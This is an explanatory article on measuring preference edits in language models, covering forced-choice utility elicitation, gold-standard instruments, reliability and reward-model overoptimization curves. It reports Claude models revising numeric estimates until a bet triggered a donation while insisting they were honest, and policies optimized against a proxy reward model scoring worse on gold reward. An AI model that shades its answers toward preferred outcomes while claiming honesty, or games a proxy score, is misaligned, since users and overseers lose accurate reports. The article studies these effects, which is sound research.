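# When a trained preference score rises and an independent measure does not: proxy and gold curves in preference editing

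## Preference edits and the questions that score them

A preference edit is an intervention meant to change which outcomes a language model prefers. Researchers make these edits by fine-tuning, which further trains the model's weights on new examples, or by activation steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activations while it runs. To tell whether an edit worked, they need an instrument, which is a fixed way of measuring a preference and consists of a question format, a set of items, a scoring rule and a setting. The usual instrument is the forced choice, which makes the model pick one of two options, typically by answering "A" or "B". The questions that score an edit often have the same form as the questions that produced it.

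In an invented example, a team wants a model to prefer relieving global poverty to getting money for itself. It fine-tunes the model on A/B questions that set the two against each other and saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every 200 steps. The first checkpoint picks the poverty option in 81% of the questions and the second in 94%. The team also asks both checkpoints to write a spending plan for a windfall, and both plans give 40% of the money to poverty relief. The A/B score therefore rises 13 points while the spending plans show no change in the preference. Spending plans may be a poor measure of the preference, or the second 200 steps may have mostly taught the model how to answer A/B questions.

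The A/B score in this example is the trained instrument, or proxy, which the edit was built to raise. The spending plans serve as a gold instrument, a different measure that had no role in the edit and stands in for the preference itself. Treating a measure as gold requires a separate argument. The general worry is that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and it has four variants, which predict different curves.

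### Asking by forced choice

Several later papers borrow their elicitation method from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and presented them to a model two at a time as observations about the world. The prompt asks "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. The answer is a stated preference and has no consequences. The wording doesn't specify whether choosing an outcome would bring it about or only mean that the model would welcome the news.

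The model is shown each pair of options in both orders, because models often lean towards one letter. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't offer that answer. Averaging over the two orders turns such a pair into a 50–50 preference, and across many models, utilities fitted to the averaged data predicted held-out choices markedly better. Averaging also means that an edit can't raise the preference score just by making the model answer "A" more often.

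In the NeurIPS 2025 version of the work, Mazeika and colleagues specify ten samples in each order, twenty in all. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also uses both orders, and it credits half a vote to each option when the model gives no usable answer. This rule is sensible for an intact model, but it could mislead after an overly strong edit, because a model too damaged to answer "A" or "B" would appear indifferent.

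Thousands of pairwise choices are hard to read, so the next step compresses them into one scale. A Thurstonian model treats the utility of each outcome $o$ as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(o)$ and variance $\sigma^2(o)$. The mean says how much the model values the outcome and the variance how unsteady its choices about that outcome are. If the draws for two outcomes are independent, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

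$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)},$$

with $s$ the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Fitting means searching for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. Suppose that $\mu(x)=0.8$, $\mu(y)=0.2$ and both variances are 0.5. The fraction is then 0.6/1, and $x$ should win 73% of the time. With both variances at 0.18 the fraction becomes 0.6/0.6, and the same difference in means gives 84%.

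Doubling every mean and standard deviation in this example would leave both percentages unchanged, and so would adding 10 to every mean. The data therefore determine the utilities only up to a shift and a change of scale. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fits separate utilities for a model in different roles and standardizes each set before comparing them. Utilities from two checkpoints of an edited model need similar treatment. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fixes the scale by setting every $\sigma$ to 1, but greater decisiveness then moves the means further apart, even if the ranking has not changed.

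Mazeika and colleagues showed that a good fit is not automatic. When they fitted the same utility model to a random answerer, it predicted 50.3% of held-out choices, against 92.0% for GPT-4o. They also found that GPT-4o's utilities were stable across seven languages, altered punctuation, rephrased questions and different option labels. Forced choice is therefore a fairly reliable instrument, at least on the unedited models they tested. These checks don't show whether it still measures the same thing after someone has trained on it.

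### Two ways to move the answer

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers directly. The developer collects A/B questions, decides how often the model should choose each option, and trains it until its probabilities for the tokens "A" and "B" match those targets. It is useful to track the choice margin, which is the log-odds the model gives the target option over the other. The margin is about 2.2 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and about 4.6 when they are 99% and 1%, but a score that counts only which option is more probable is the same in both cases.

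Other fine-tuned edits target narrower preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes an open model to have preset attitudes to risk and reports that the model's choices match those attitudes with high precision. The test is again a forced choice, here among assets described by an expected return and a standard deviation.

Activation steering works on the running model. At some layer the model represents the text so far as a vector $h$, and steering replaces it with

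$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is a direction that researchers associate with the preference and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. One common way to find $v$ is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract the average activation on one set from the average on the other. Setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the original model, which makes steering easy to turn up by degrees.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) splits the effect of an intervention into two log-odds, computed from a matched pair of completions that differ in the target concept. The ratio of their probabilities gives the preference, and their total probability gives what the paper calls utility, meaning competence at the task rather than a Thurstonian score. When an intervention raises preference while lowering utility, the output often becomes incoherent or violates the instructions. A score based only on the ratio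 would miss this, because the ratio can keep rising while both completions become improbable.

Training steps and steering strength both describe how hard someone has pushed an edit, the optimization pressure, but 400 steps and a strength of 4 have no common unit. KL divergence supplies one. It measures how far the edited model's output distribution has moved from the original's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{edit}} \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{edit}}(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{edit}}(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

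The sum runs over the possible outputs $y$ to a prompt, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and the logarithm is natural, so the divergence is measured in nats. Researchers average the result over many prompts. If the original model answers "A" with probability 0.6 and the edited one with 0.9, the divergence for that answer is 0.23 nats. At 0.99 it is 0.46, and it never passes 0.51, however large the choice margin becomes. The divergence therefore depends heavily on whether the answers are one letter or a page long.

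### The utility-control experiment

*Utility Engineering* also reports a preference edit, and its results are a good test of what a forced-choice score can show. Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace the preferences of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, they drew six citizen profiles from US census data, with details such as age, occupation and income, and gave each a random party affiliation. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then voted in the role of each citizen. The share of the six votes for an option became its target probability $p$.

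The questions came from 373 outcomes, which allow 69,378 pairs. The experiment used 12,746 of them, 10,196 for training and 2,550 for testing. Training minimized the sum of two terms. The first is a cross-entropy on the answer tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{utility}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-p\log P_\theta(o_1 \mid q) - (1-p)\log P_\theta(o_2 \mid q)\right].$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the two answer tokens, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the model gives them. The second term protects the model's general abilities. It penalizes the squared distance, at every layer, between the edited model's hidden states and the original's on texts from a separate instruction-following dataset. The output layer stayed frozen, and training ran for two epochs over the questions.

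The targets are soft, so the first term does not always push the margin up. After a 5–1 vote, the loss is lowest when the model gives the majority answer a probability of 5/6, which is a margin of 1.6. A wider margin raises the loss. After a unanimous vote, training can keep widening the margin for as long as it runs.

The model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of the 2,550 test questions before the edit and 90.6% afterwards. The sampling error on the second figure is roughly 0.6 points, so the rise is too large to be sampling error.

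It is less clear what the rising score measured. The six votes are a rough guide to the views of any larger public. If the simulated population split 60–40 on a question, six random members would tie 28% of the time and give the wrong majority another 18%. A score of 90.6% would not be possible if most questions were that close, so most of the votes must have been lopsided. A single language model also simulated every voter. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the conference version, where they call the assembly experiments proof-of-concept demonstrations.

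The larger problem is the split between training and test. The test questions are held-out items, meaning new questions in the format used for training, but the experiment did not hold out outcomes. Each question involves two outcomes, so an average outcome appeared in about 55 training questions (2 × 10,196 / 373) before the test paired it with a new alternative. A model could answer most of the test by learning one number for each of the 373 outcomes and comparing two numbers, without learning any reason for the ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* holds out pairs in the same way to check whether fitted utilities predict choices, which is a fine use of the method. When used to test an edit, the method shows that the model learned a ranking and did not just memorize answers. It cannot show that the ranking extends to outcomes absent from training, or that it affects anything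 besides which letter the model picks.

The loss gives another reason for caution, though this is an inference that the experiment did not test. The first term changes the model on A/B questions, while the second penalizes changes to its internal states on ordinary instructions. If a preference normally appears in ordinary text, the second term works against changing it there. The size of this effect depends on how often the protected dataset involves the edited preferences.

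One of the reported figures comes from open-ended questions rather than the A/B format. The researchers asked the model, for example, which painting it would save from a burning museum, and counted how often its free answer named the option with the highest forced-choice utility. This "utility maximization" score fell from 36.6% to 30.0%, which Mazeika and colleagues describe as mostly preserved. That is a fair reading, but a fall would also be expected if the edit had changed the model's A/B choices more than its free answers. The paper does not give the number of questions. With 100 questions and two independent runs, the standard error of the difference would be about as large as the difference itself. The score also compares the free answers with the model's own utilities, not with the assembly's preferences, so it could hold steady even if neither the answers nor the utilities had changed.

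The claim that the edit reduced political bias rests on the same kind of forced-choice questions as the edit itself, so it is not an independent check. Mazeika and colleagues used these questions to elicit utilities for 150 US policy proposals, and did the same for more than 30 simulated politicians and party averages. They then reduced the results to two dimensions by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. The edited model sits away from the cluster of other language models on the plot, and they conclude that bias is "visibly reduced", but they don't quantify the reduction. The axes have no political meaning fixed in advance, and the simulated politicians were played by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the same model that cast the assembly's votes. The plot may show that the edit affects answers to other forced-choice questions, but it does not show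 what the edited model would write if a user asked it about abortion or taxes.

All of these figures come from two points, before training and after two epochs, so they don't show how the scores changed in between. Agreement with the assembly might have reached 90% early in the first epoch, with the rest of the training only widening margins, and the open-ended score might have risen before it fell.

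## What makes a second instrument the gold standard

In the utility-control experiment, agreement with the citizens' assembly rose while the open-ended score fell. Whether that fall counts against the edit depends on whether the open-ended questions were a gold instrument. An instrument is gold for a particular edit if it meets four conditions:

1. It played no part in the edit. It supplied no training examples or targets, and nobody consulted it when choosing the learning rate, the checkpoint, the steering direction or the steering strength.
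2. It concerns the preference that the edit targets.
3. It reaches its score by a different route, so that a model which had only learned to answer the trained questions would not score higher on it.
4. Evidence from before the edit shows that its score moves when the preference moves.

The open-ended questions fail the second condition, because their score took no account of the assembly's preferences.

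The first condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose the team in the invented example scores spending plans at ten checkpoints and releases the checkpoint with the best plans. The team has now used the plans to choose the edit, and the winning score is partly luck. To find out how good that checkpoint is, the team needs fresh plans, and preferably another kind of task.

Whether an instrument is gold also depends on the edit. If the team had fine-tuned the model on spending plans, the A/B questions could have served as the gold instrument.

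### Held-out items, paraphrases and capability tests

Held-out items meet the first condition but not the third, so even a very good result on them doesn't prove a real preference. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, utilities fitted to some of the models' choices predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%, but they didn't predict which outcomes would make the models write better. Holding out a whole kind of outcome, such as training on countries and testing on animal species, would be a harder test of an edit, but it would still use the trained format.

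Paraphrasing a question guards against accidents of wording, but a harder test changes nearly everything except the question's subject. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate leisure activities from 0 to 100 by how much they would enjoy them. This rating differs from an A/B choice in format and scoring, so it would expose an edit that had only changed how the model uses the letters. An edit that taught the model to claim a preference whenever asked about it would still go undetected, so a researcher who suspects this needs an instrument that doesn't ask the model what it prefers.

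A general capability test, such as a mathematics exam or a rating of writing quality, doesn't meet the second condition. But the same measurements can still be used to study both ability and preference. Suppose judges score essays that a model writes for a prize it prefers and for a prize it doesn't. The average score across all the essays measures ability, and the difference in average score between the two prizes measures whether the preference affects the model's work. If an edit lowers the quality of both sets of essays by the same amount, the overall average falls but the difference stays the same.

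### Open-ended answers and concrete dilemmas

Judged open-ended answers measure what a model favours when nobody lists the options. Their main weakness is the judge, which is usually another language model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the judges somewhat favoured longer texts on three of the four writing tasks. Those judges rated quality, not values, but a judge of values could have the same bias. An edit that made the model wordier would then raise the gold score. Scoring answers by a quantity they contain, such as the share of a budget that goes to poverty relief, reduces the problem.

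Another option is to avoid the subject of values. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate, for example, the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet and promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold in one version, or below it in another. Most models gave different estimates in the two versions. Claude models often kept revising their figure until it triggered the donation, while repeating that their estimate was honest. Comparing the two versions reveals this bias, which a judge that took the models' statements at face value would miss.

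In another of their tests, a user asked for a random choice between two activities, and the models favoured those they had separately rated highly. The correlation between rating and selection rate was 0.82 for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting and 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.8. This is a good indirect measure because the request gives the model no reason to show a preference. However, the activities that models rated highly were mostly also those they considered good for the user, and for Opus 4.8 the user's welfare explained the picks better than the model's own ratings did. The measure is also fragile. When Opus 4.8 had a tool that returned the current time, which it could use to randomize, the correlation changed from 0.46 to −0.24 even though the model's preferences had not changed.

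Concrete dilemmas make the model act on a value instead of endorsing it. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 dilemmas from AIRiskDilemmas, which Chiu and colleagues generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A typical dilemma puts the model in charge of monitoring a clinical trial and offers two actions. Each action is labelled with the values that support it, such as truthfulness or protection. When the model picks an action, the values supporting that action get a win and those supporting the other get a loss. The Elo system, which is used to rank chess players, then ranks 16 values from these wins and losses.

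The labels are a weak point because a language model assigned them, although human annotators checked them, and because one action often has several. Letting a lie stand to save a life can be labeled as both protection and care, so an edit that strengthened only one of these would seem to strengthen both. Each dilemma is also still a choice between two options, so the dilemmas only partly meet the third condition. They can show that a ranking fails to carry over from abstract questions to situations, but not that it fails to carry over from choosing an action to taking it.

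### Decisions under uncertainty

A doctor who orders many unnecessary follow-ups behaves as if a missed disease were much worse than a false alarm. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to DeepSeek-R1, Llama-4 Scout and GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, using cases about structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each case, the model estimated the probability $p$ that the patient had the condition. Separately, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers then searched for the penalties for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that best explained the model's decisions, given $p$.

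If deferral is not an option, diagnosing the condition has the lower expected cost when

$$p\,c_{FN} > (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{1}{1+c_{FN}/c_{FP}}.$$

A model that starts to diagnose disease at a probability of 20% treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. The method infers this weighting from the model's diagnoses without asking the model to state it, which makes it attractive as a gold instrument for an edit that trained the model to state such weightings.

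Yamin and colleagues also asked the models to state their costs. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each set of costs, combined with the model's probabilities, led to the decision the model made.

| Model | Stated costs, whole domain | Stated costs, specific case | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
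| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The inferred costs had an advantage because they were fitted to the models' decisions, but a fit with so few parameters can't absorb much noise. For three of the four models, the difference is too large to dismiss. For Llama, the costs it stated for specific cases did almost as well as the inferred ones.

The method requires knowing the probabilities the model acts on. Random errors in the stated probabilities have little effect. In a simulation, errors of about 10% moved the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%. A systematic error would be worse. If the model in the example states 20% but acts on 33%, the cost ratio is 2, not 4. An edit would create such an error if it changed the probabilities the model states without changing the ones it acts on.

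Another problem is that several models deferred almost every time in some domains, so the fit gave deferral a cost near zero and had few diagnoses from which to estimate how those models weigh the two errors. Adding a probability to the prompt made the models more decisive and changed the inferred costs. Anyone who uses this instrument on a series of checkpoints should therefore keep the prompt fixed and report the deferral rate.

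*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) infers preferences from games in which players must balance their own payoff against other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment. Its model of how players choose allows for short-sighted planning, repetition of earlier moves and random lapses, so a careless move doesn't automatically count as a selfish one. Preferences measured by 15 standard elicitation tests did not consistently predict how the language models played, but models of behaviour fitted to one game retained predictive value in the others.

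### Whether a preferred outcome improves the work

People often work harder for outcomes they want. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether seven language models do the same. The researchers fitted each model's utilities for outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies, then asked the model to write essays, grant abstracts and incident postmortems, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three language models compared the resulting texts in both orders without seeing the outcomes, and the majority decided.

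Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Larger differences in utility did not help, nor did letting the models reason before writing the essays.

A null result like this could also mean that the judges can't see differences in quality, or that the models were already doing their best. Other comparisons make both explanations unlikely:

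- An explicit instruction to work hard won 76.8% of the time and gave a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations.
- Describing the model as "world-class" won 61.2% of the time against describing it as "skilled".
- Entries for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated cause.

The harmful causes are the most informative control because they show that models can react to what the sponsor will fund. They also limit the conclusion, because the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject. Some values may therefore affect effort even though the fitted utilities did not.

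Scores on this test are at chance before any edit, so the test can detect little loss when used as a gold instrument. If scores are still at chance afterwards, the edit may have left a motive intact, or there may have been none to remove. The test is better suited to an edit meant to create a motive, where a rise from 51% to 65% would be impressive.

Betley and colleagues found more positive results with a different kind of effort. They told models to send a small sum in bitcoin to a recipient, made every transfer fail, and counted how often the model tried again. The number of attempts correlated with how much the model said it would like a donation to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Betley and colleagues call the experiment exploratory. With only about fifteen recipients, the standard 95% confidence interval for Gemini's correlation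 includes zero. A 300-turn limit also cut off 12.5% of Gemini's runs, so some of its average attempt counts are too low.

The two results don't contradict each other. A model may try harder when the task itself brings about something it likes, yet write no better for a prize that a sponsor promises. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also found that results depended on the behaviour. Preferences were associated with donation advice and refusals, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models put in more effort and performed better on tasks they had rated as more motivating. This is weaker evidence than a test that holds the task fixed and varies only the outcome, because a model's rating of a task may partly reflect how well it expects to do.

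### Stated and revealed preferences before any edit

A stated preference is what a model endorses in the abstract, and a revealed preference is what it picks in a particular situation. The two often differ in unedited models. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions on topics such as morality, risk, fairness and reciprocity, with ten paraphrases of each. They compared how often a model chose a principle when asked the general question with how often it followed that principle in specific scenarios. The mean absolute difference was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, the difference for GPT-4.1 was 1.0, a complete reversal.

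These figures probably overstate the inconsistency. An absolute difference can't be negative, so noise pushes it up. If a model chose between two answers with equal probability on ten general and ten specific prompts, the expected absolute difference would be about 0.18. Some pairs also don't test the same preference twice. One general question asks whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner, while the matching scenario has the model play Peter, choosing between Veronica and Flora. A model can answer that most people prefer looks and still have Peter choose money without contradicting itself. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, objects to this prompt and to one that treats a choice of pronoun for a nurse or an engineer as gender bias.

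*Mind the Gap*, which Nottingham also co-authored, shows how much the measured gap depends on the answers models are allowed to give. Mahajan and colleagues had 24 models compare the 16 values abstractly and then choose in the dilemmas described above. They measured agreement between the two parts with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. When the models had to pick a side in both parts, agreement varied widely from model to model. They then allowed "equal" and "depends" in the abstract comparisons and left those answers out of the ranking. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

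The likely reason is that a forced choice gives a firm priority and a near tie the same weight. A model might put privacy above creativity however the question is worded, but choose between justice and care almost at random. If it can decline the close comparisons, the ranking relies on the firm ones. However, the models gave neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the abstract comparisons, which left some rankings with little data. The correlations are also imprecise because they cover only 16 values. The usual 95% interval is about −0.3 to 0.6 for a correlation of 0.2, and about 0.3 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.7.

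When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many models. So few decisive choices remained that the revealed ranking was mostly noise.

Agreement before the edit is the baseline for every later curve. A correlation of 0.2 after an edit is a serious loss if it was 0.7 before, but no loss if it was already 0.2. The answer options have to stay the same throughout. The share of neutral answers should be reported with the correlation, because training on A/B questions could easily make a model more willing to take sides, which would change the measured agreement even if its priorities stayed the same.

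### The ceiling that unreliability sets

Two instruments can measure exactly the same preference and still correlate imperfectly, because each contains error. The reliability of an instrument is the share of the variance in its scores that would recur if researchers measured again with equivalent items. Assume that each outcome's score is a stable part plus an error, and that the errors of the two instruments are unrelated. The errors then add nothing to the covariance, but they do widen the spread of both sets of scores, which lowers the correlation:

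$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{stable}}\sqrt{R_P R_G}.$$

Here $R_P$ and $R_G$ are the reliabilities of the proxy and the gold instrument, and $r_{\text{stable}}$ is the correlation between the stable parts. Since $r_{\text{stable}}$ can't exceed 1, the observed correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{R_P R_G}$. With reliabilities of 0.9 for the A/B questions and 0.6 for the spending plans, that ceiling is $\sqrt{0.54}$, or about 0.73. If a team observes a correlation of 0.50 with these instruments, its estimate for the stable parts is 0.50/0.73, or about 0.68.

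To estimate reliability, the team can split the gold items at random into two halves and correlate their scores. Each half is less reliable than the full set, so the Spearman–Brown formula converts the correlation $r$ between the halves into a reliability of $2r/(1+r)$ for the full set. A correlation of 0.43 gives a reliability of 0.6. Doubling the number of gold items would raise the reliability to 0.75 and the ceiling to 0.82. Running the same prompts again cannot replace this test. Mahajan and colleagues used deterministic decoding, which gives nearly identical answers each time, but that consistency does not show how the ranking would change with a different set of dilemmas.

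The ceiling can change during an edit. Suppose the stable parts correlate at 0.8 throughout, but the edit makes the spending plans more erratic and halves their reliability to 0.3. The observed correlation then falls from 0.59 to 0.42 only because of the added noise. Each checkpoint that matters therefore needs its own reliability estimate. Average scores are less vulnerable because random error makes the mean share of money for poverty relief less certain but doesn't bias it.

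The formula fails when the instruments' errors are related. For example, two A/B instruments may share a bias towards cautious-sounding options, which inflates their correlation. High agreement between similar instruments is therefore poor evidence that either is a gold standard.

### From a falling gold score to a failed edit

Suppose the A/B score rises and the gold score falls. The conclusion that the edit failed to strengthen the preference needs four premises:

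1. The gold score tracked the preference before the edit.
2. It still tracks the preference after the edit.
3. The fall does not come from general damage to the model.
4. The model has a preference to track.

The gold score may never have tracked the preference. The random choices of activities may have reflected concern for the user, and spending plans may reflect what the model has read about budgets. The best way to check is to change the preference by some other means and see whether the score changes too. Abels and colleagues gave their models 24 different profiles of priorities, and the preferences they inferred from the games broadly matched the instructions. Yamin and colleagues told models which costs to use and found that the inferred costs usually moved in the right direction. These checks help, but an instruction may change the preference a model displays without changing its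 own, so two gold instruments with different weaknesses provide stronger evidence than one.

Even a good instrument may stop working once the edit has changed the model. The model might begin to defer in every medical case or answer "depends" to every dilemma, and its gold score would then fall for reasons unrelated to the preference. Experiments on reward models largely avoid this because their gold score comes from a separate, fixed model, whereas in preference editing the edited model produces both the proxy and gold scores. Researchers can repeat the instruction check on the edited model and score preferences the edit was not meant to change. If the scores for those preferences fall just as far, the instrument has probably changed.

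General damage is a simpler explanation. A model that can no longer write coherently will produce poor spending plans whatever it prefers. Capability tests at the same checkpoint can make this explanation less likely, and so can a gold score based on the difference between two conditions, as in the essay example. Severe damage still makes such a score uninformative, because two incoherent essays differ only by chance.

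The most basic objection is that the model has no preference to track. On this view, a forced choice makes the model produce an answer, and the regularity of its answers shows only that it applies similar rules to similar questions. A model can rank outcomes by the number of lives saved when asked, without being disposed to act on that ranking. The shifts between general questions and scenarios, the high rates of "depends" and the null result on effort all fit this view. If it is correct, a falling gold score can't show that the edit failed to move the preference.

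Some evidence points the other way. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a direction in the activations of two models that tracks their task preferences as these shift across prompts and situations. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* explains that the shift matters because a probe that only recognizes mathematics problems could predict the preferences of a model that likes them, but would fail once the context made the model prefer something else. This supports a real internal basis for choices between tasks, though it is weaker evidence about preferences for outcomes such as lower global poverty. The rise to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B also suggests that some priorities are firm enough to appear in both abstract comparisons and dilemmas.

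Something stable carried over from one game to another, which we wouldn't expect if the model had no preferences, but the standard elicitation tests did not consistently detect it. The sceptic may therefore be right that many elicited answers don't reflect a preference, but wrong that the model has none.

Much of the practical argument holds whether or not the model has an underlying preference. If the A/B score rises and the spending plans get worse, and the model is otherwise undamaged, then the edit did not carry over to spending plans. A developer who wants the model to put money into poverty relief needs to know little else.

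## How gold reward rises and falls when a reward model is optimized

Plotting a trained score and a gold score against optimization pressure comes from work on reward models. A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers train it on comparisons so that it gives higher scores to the responses people prefer, then optimize a second model, the policy, to write responses that score well. Researchers had often seen quality fall when optimization went on too long, but they had not measured the fall carefully, because people would have had to judge new responses at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using another reward model in place of human judges.

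### A reward model in the role of the human

A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters, and its score counted as the true quality of a response. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the winner. They kept a tenth of these labels for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. The labels recorded which response had won but not by how much.

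They then optimized the policy against a proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The policy's weights stay the same, and a larger n means more optimization pressure. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm called PPO changes the weights step by step so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The gold model scored the results of both methods but was not used in the optimization.

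This gold model breaks the first condition for a gold instrument, because the proxies learned from its labels. That does no harm here, because Gao and colleagues defined its score as the truth and studied how that score changes when someone optimizes an imperfect copy of the model. The design can't show whether the gold model agrees with people. They name this as the main limitation, because human labels can also miss what people want and the experiment leaves out that second source of error.

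Because reward scores have no natural zero or unit, the researchers shifted every model's scores so that the unoptimized policy's average score was zero. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1 and rescaled the proxy scores to match the gold model's confidence.

The curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts. For a single prompt, the relation between proxy and gold scores is rough, as one of their examples shows. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55.

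### Two laws for the gold score

Gao and colleagues measured pressure by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original. For best-of-n they computed it from the formula

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a proof by Beirami and colleagues that this is an upper bound. The true divergence is smaller if, for example, the policy often repeats the same response.

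The laws are simplest in terms of the square root of the divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. If $R$ is the gain in gold score over the original policy, then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ sets the early gain, and $b$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different variants of Goodhart's law. Both must be fitted to data, and their values differ between optimization methods.

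Setting the derivative to zero locates each peak. For best-of-n, the derivative is $a - 2bd$, so the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ with a height of $a^2/4b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives $a/2b$, the position of the maximum, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the derivative is $a - b\log d - b$, so the gold score peaks at $d = \exp(a/b - 1)$ with a height of $b\exp(a/b - 1)$. It returns to zero at $d = \exp(a/b)$, about 2.7 times the distance to the peak.

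Suppose that $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at $d = 2.5$, where the gain is $2.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1.25$ standard deviations. At $d = 5$ the gain is zero, so the selected responses are no better than the policy's ordinary ones. These points correspond to 6.25 and 25 nats. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, but reaching zero again would take some 200 billion, so no best-of-n experiment will trace the whole curve. With the same coefficients, the reinforcement-learning law would put the peak at $d = e^4$, or roughly 3,000 nats, so coefficients fitted to one law should not be used in the other.

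The best support for the best-of-n law is that it predicted new data. Gao and colleagues chose its form when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The law fitted to the earlier range extrapolated well. The reinforcement-learning law also extrapolated from low divergences to higher ones, but this was an easier test because they had already seen those data when they chose its form. The reinforcement-learning law is also wrong near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ makes the slope finite, but that version extrapolated much worse.

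They found no satisfactory law for the proxy score. It kept rising, roughly in proportion to $d$ at high divergences, but a straight line predicted it poorly. The two laws therefore describe only the gold curve, and a team that wants to know the proxy-gold gap has to measure both scores.

### Why more selection can make things worse

Best-of-n uses only the ranking that the proxy gives the responses. Let $u$ be a response's rank, from 0 for the lowest proxy score to 1 for the highest, and let $g(u)$ be the average gold score of responses at that rank. The highest of n random ranks has density $n u^{n-1}$, so the expected gold score is

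$$f(n) = \int_0^1 g(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

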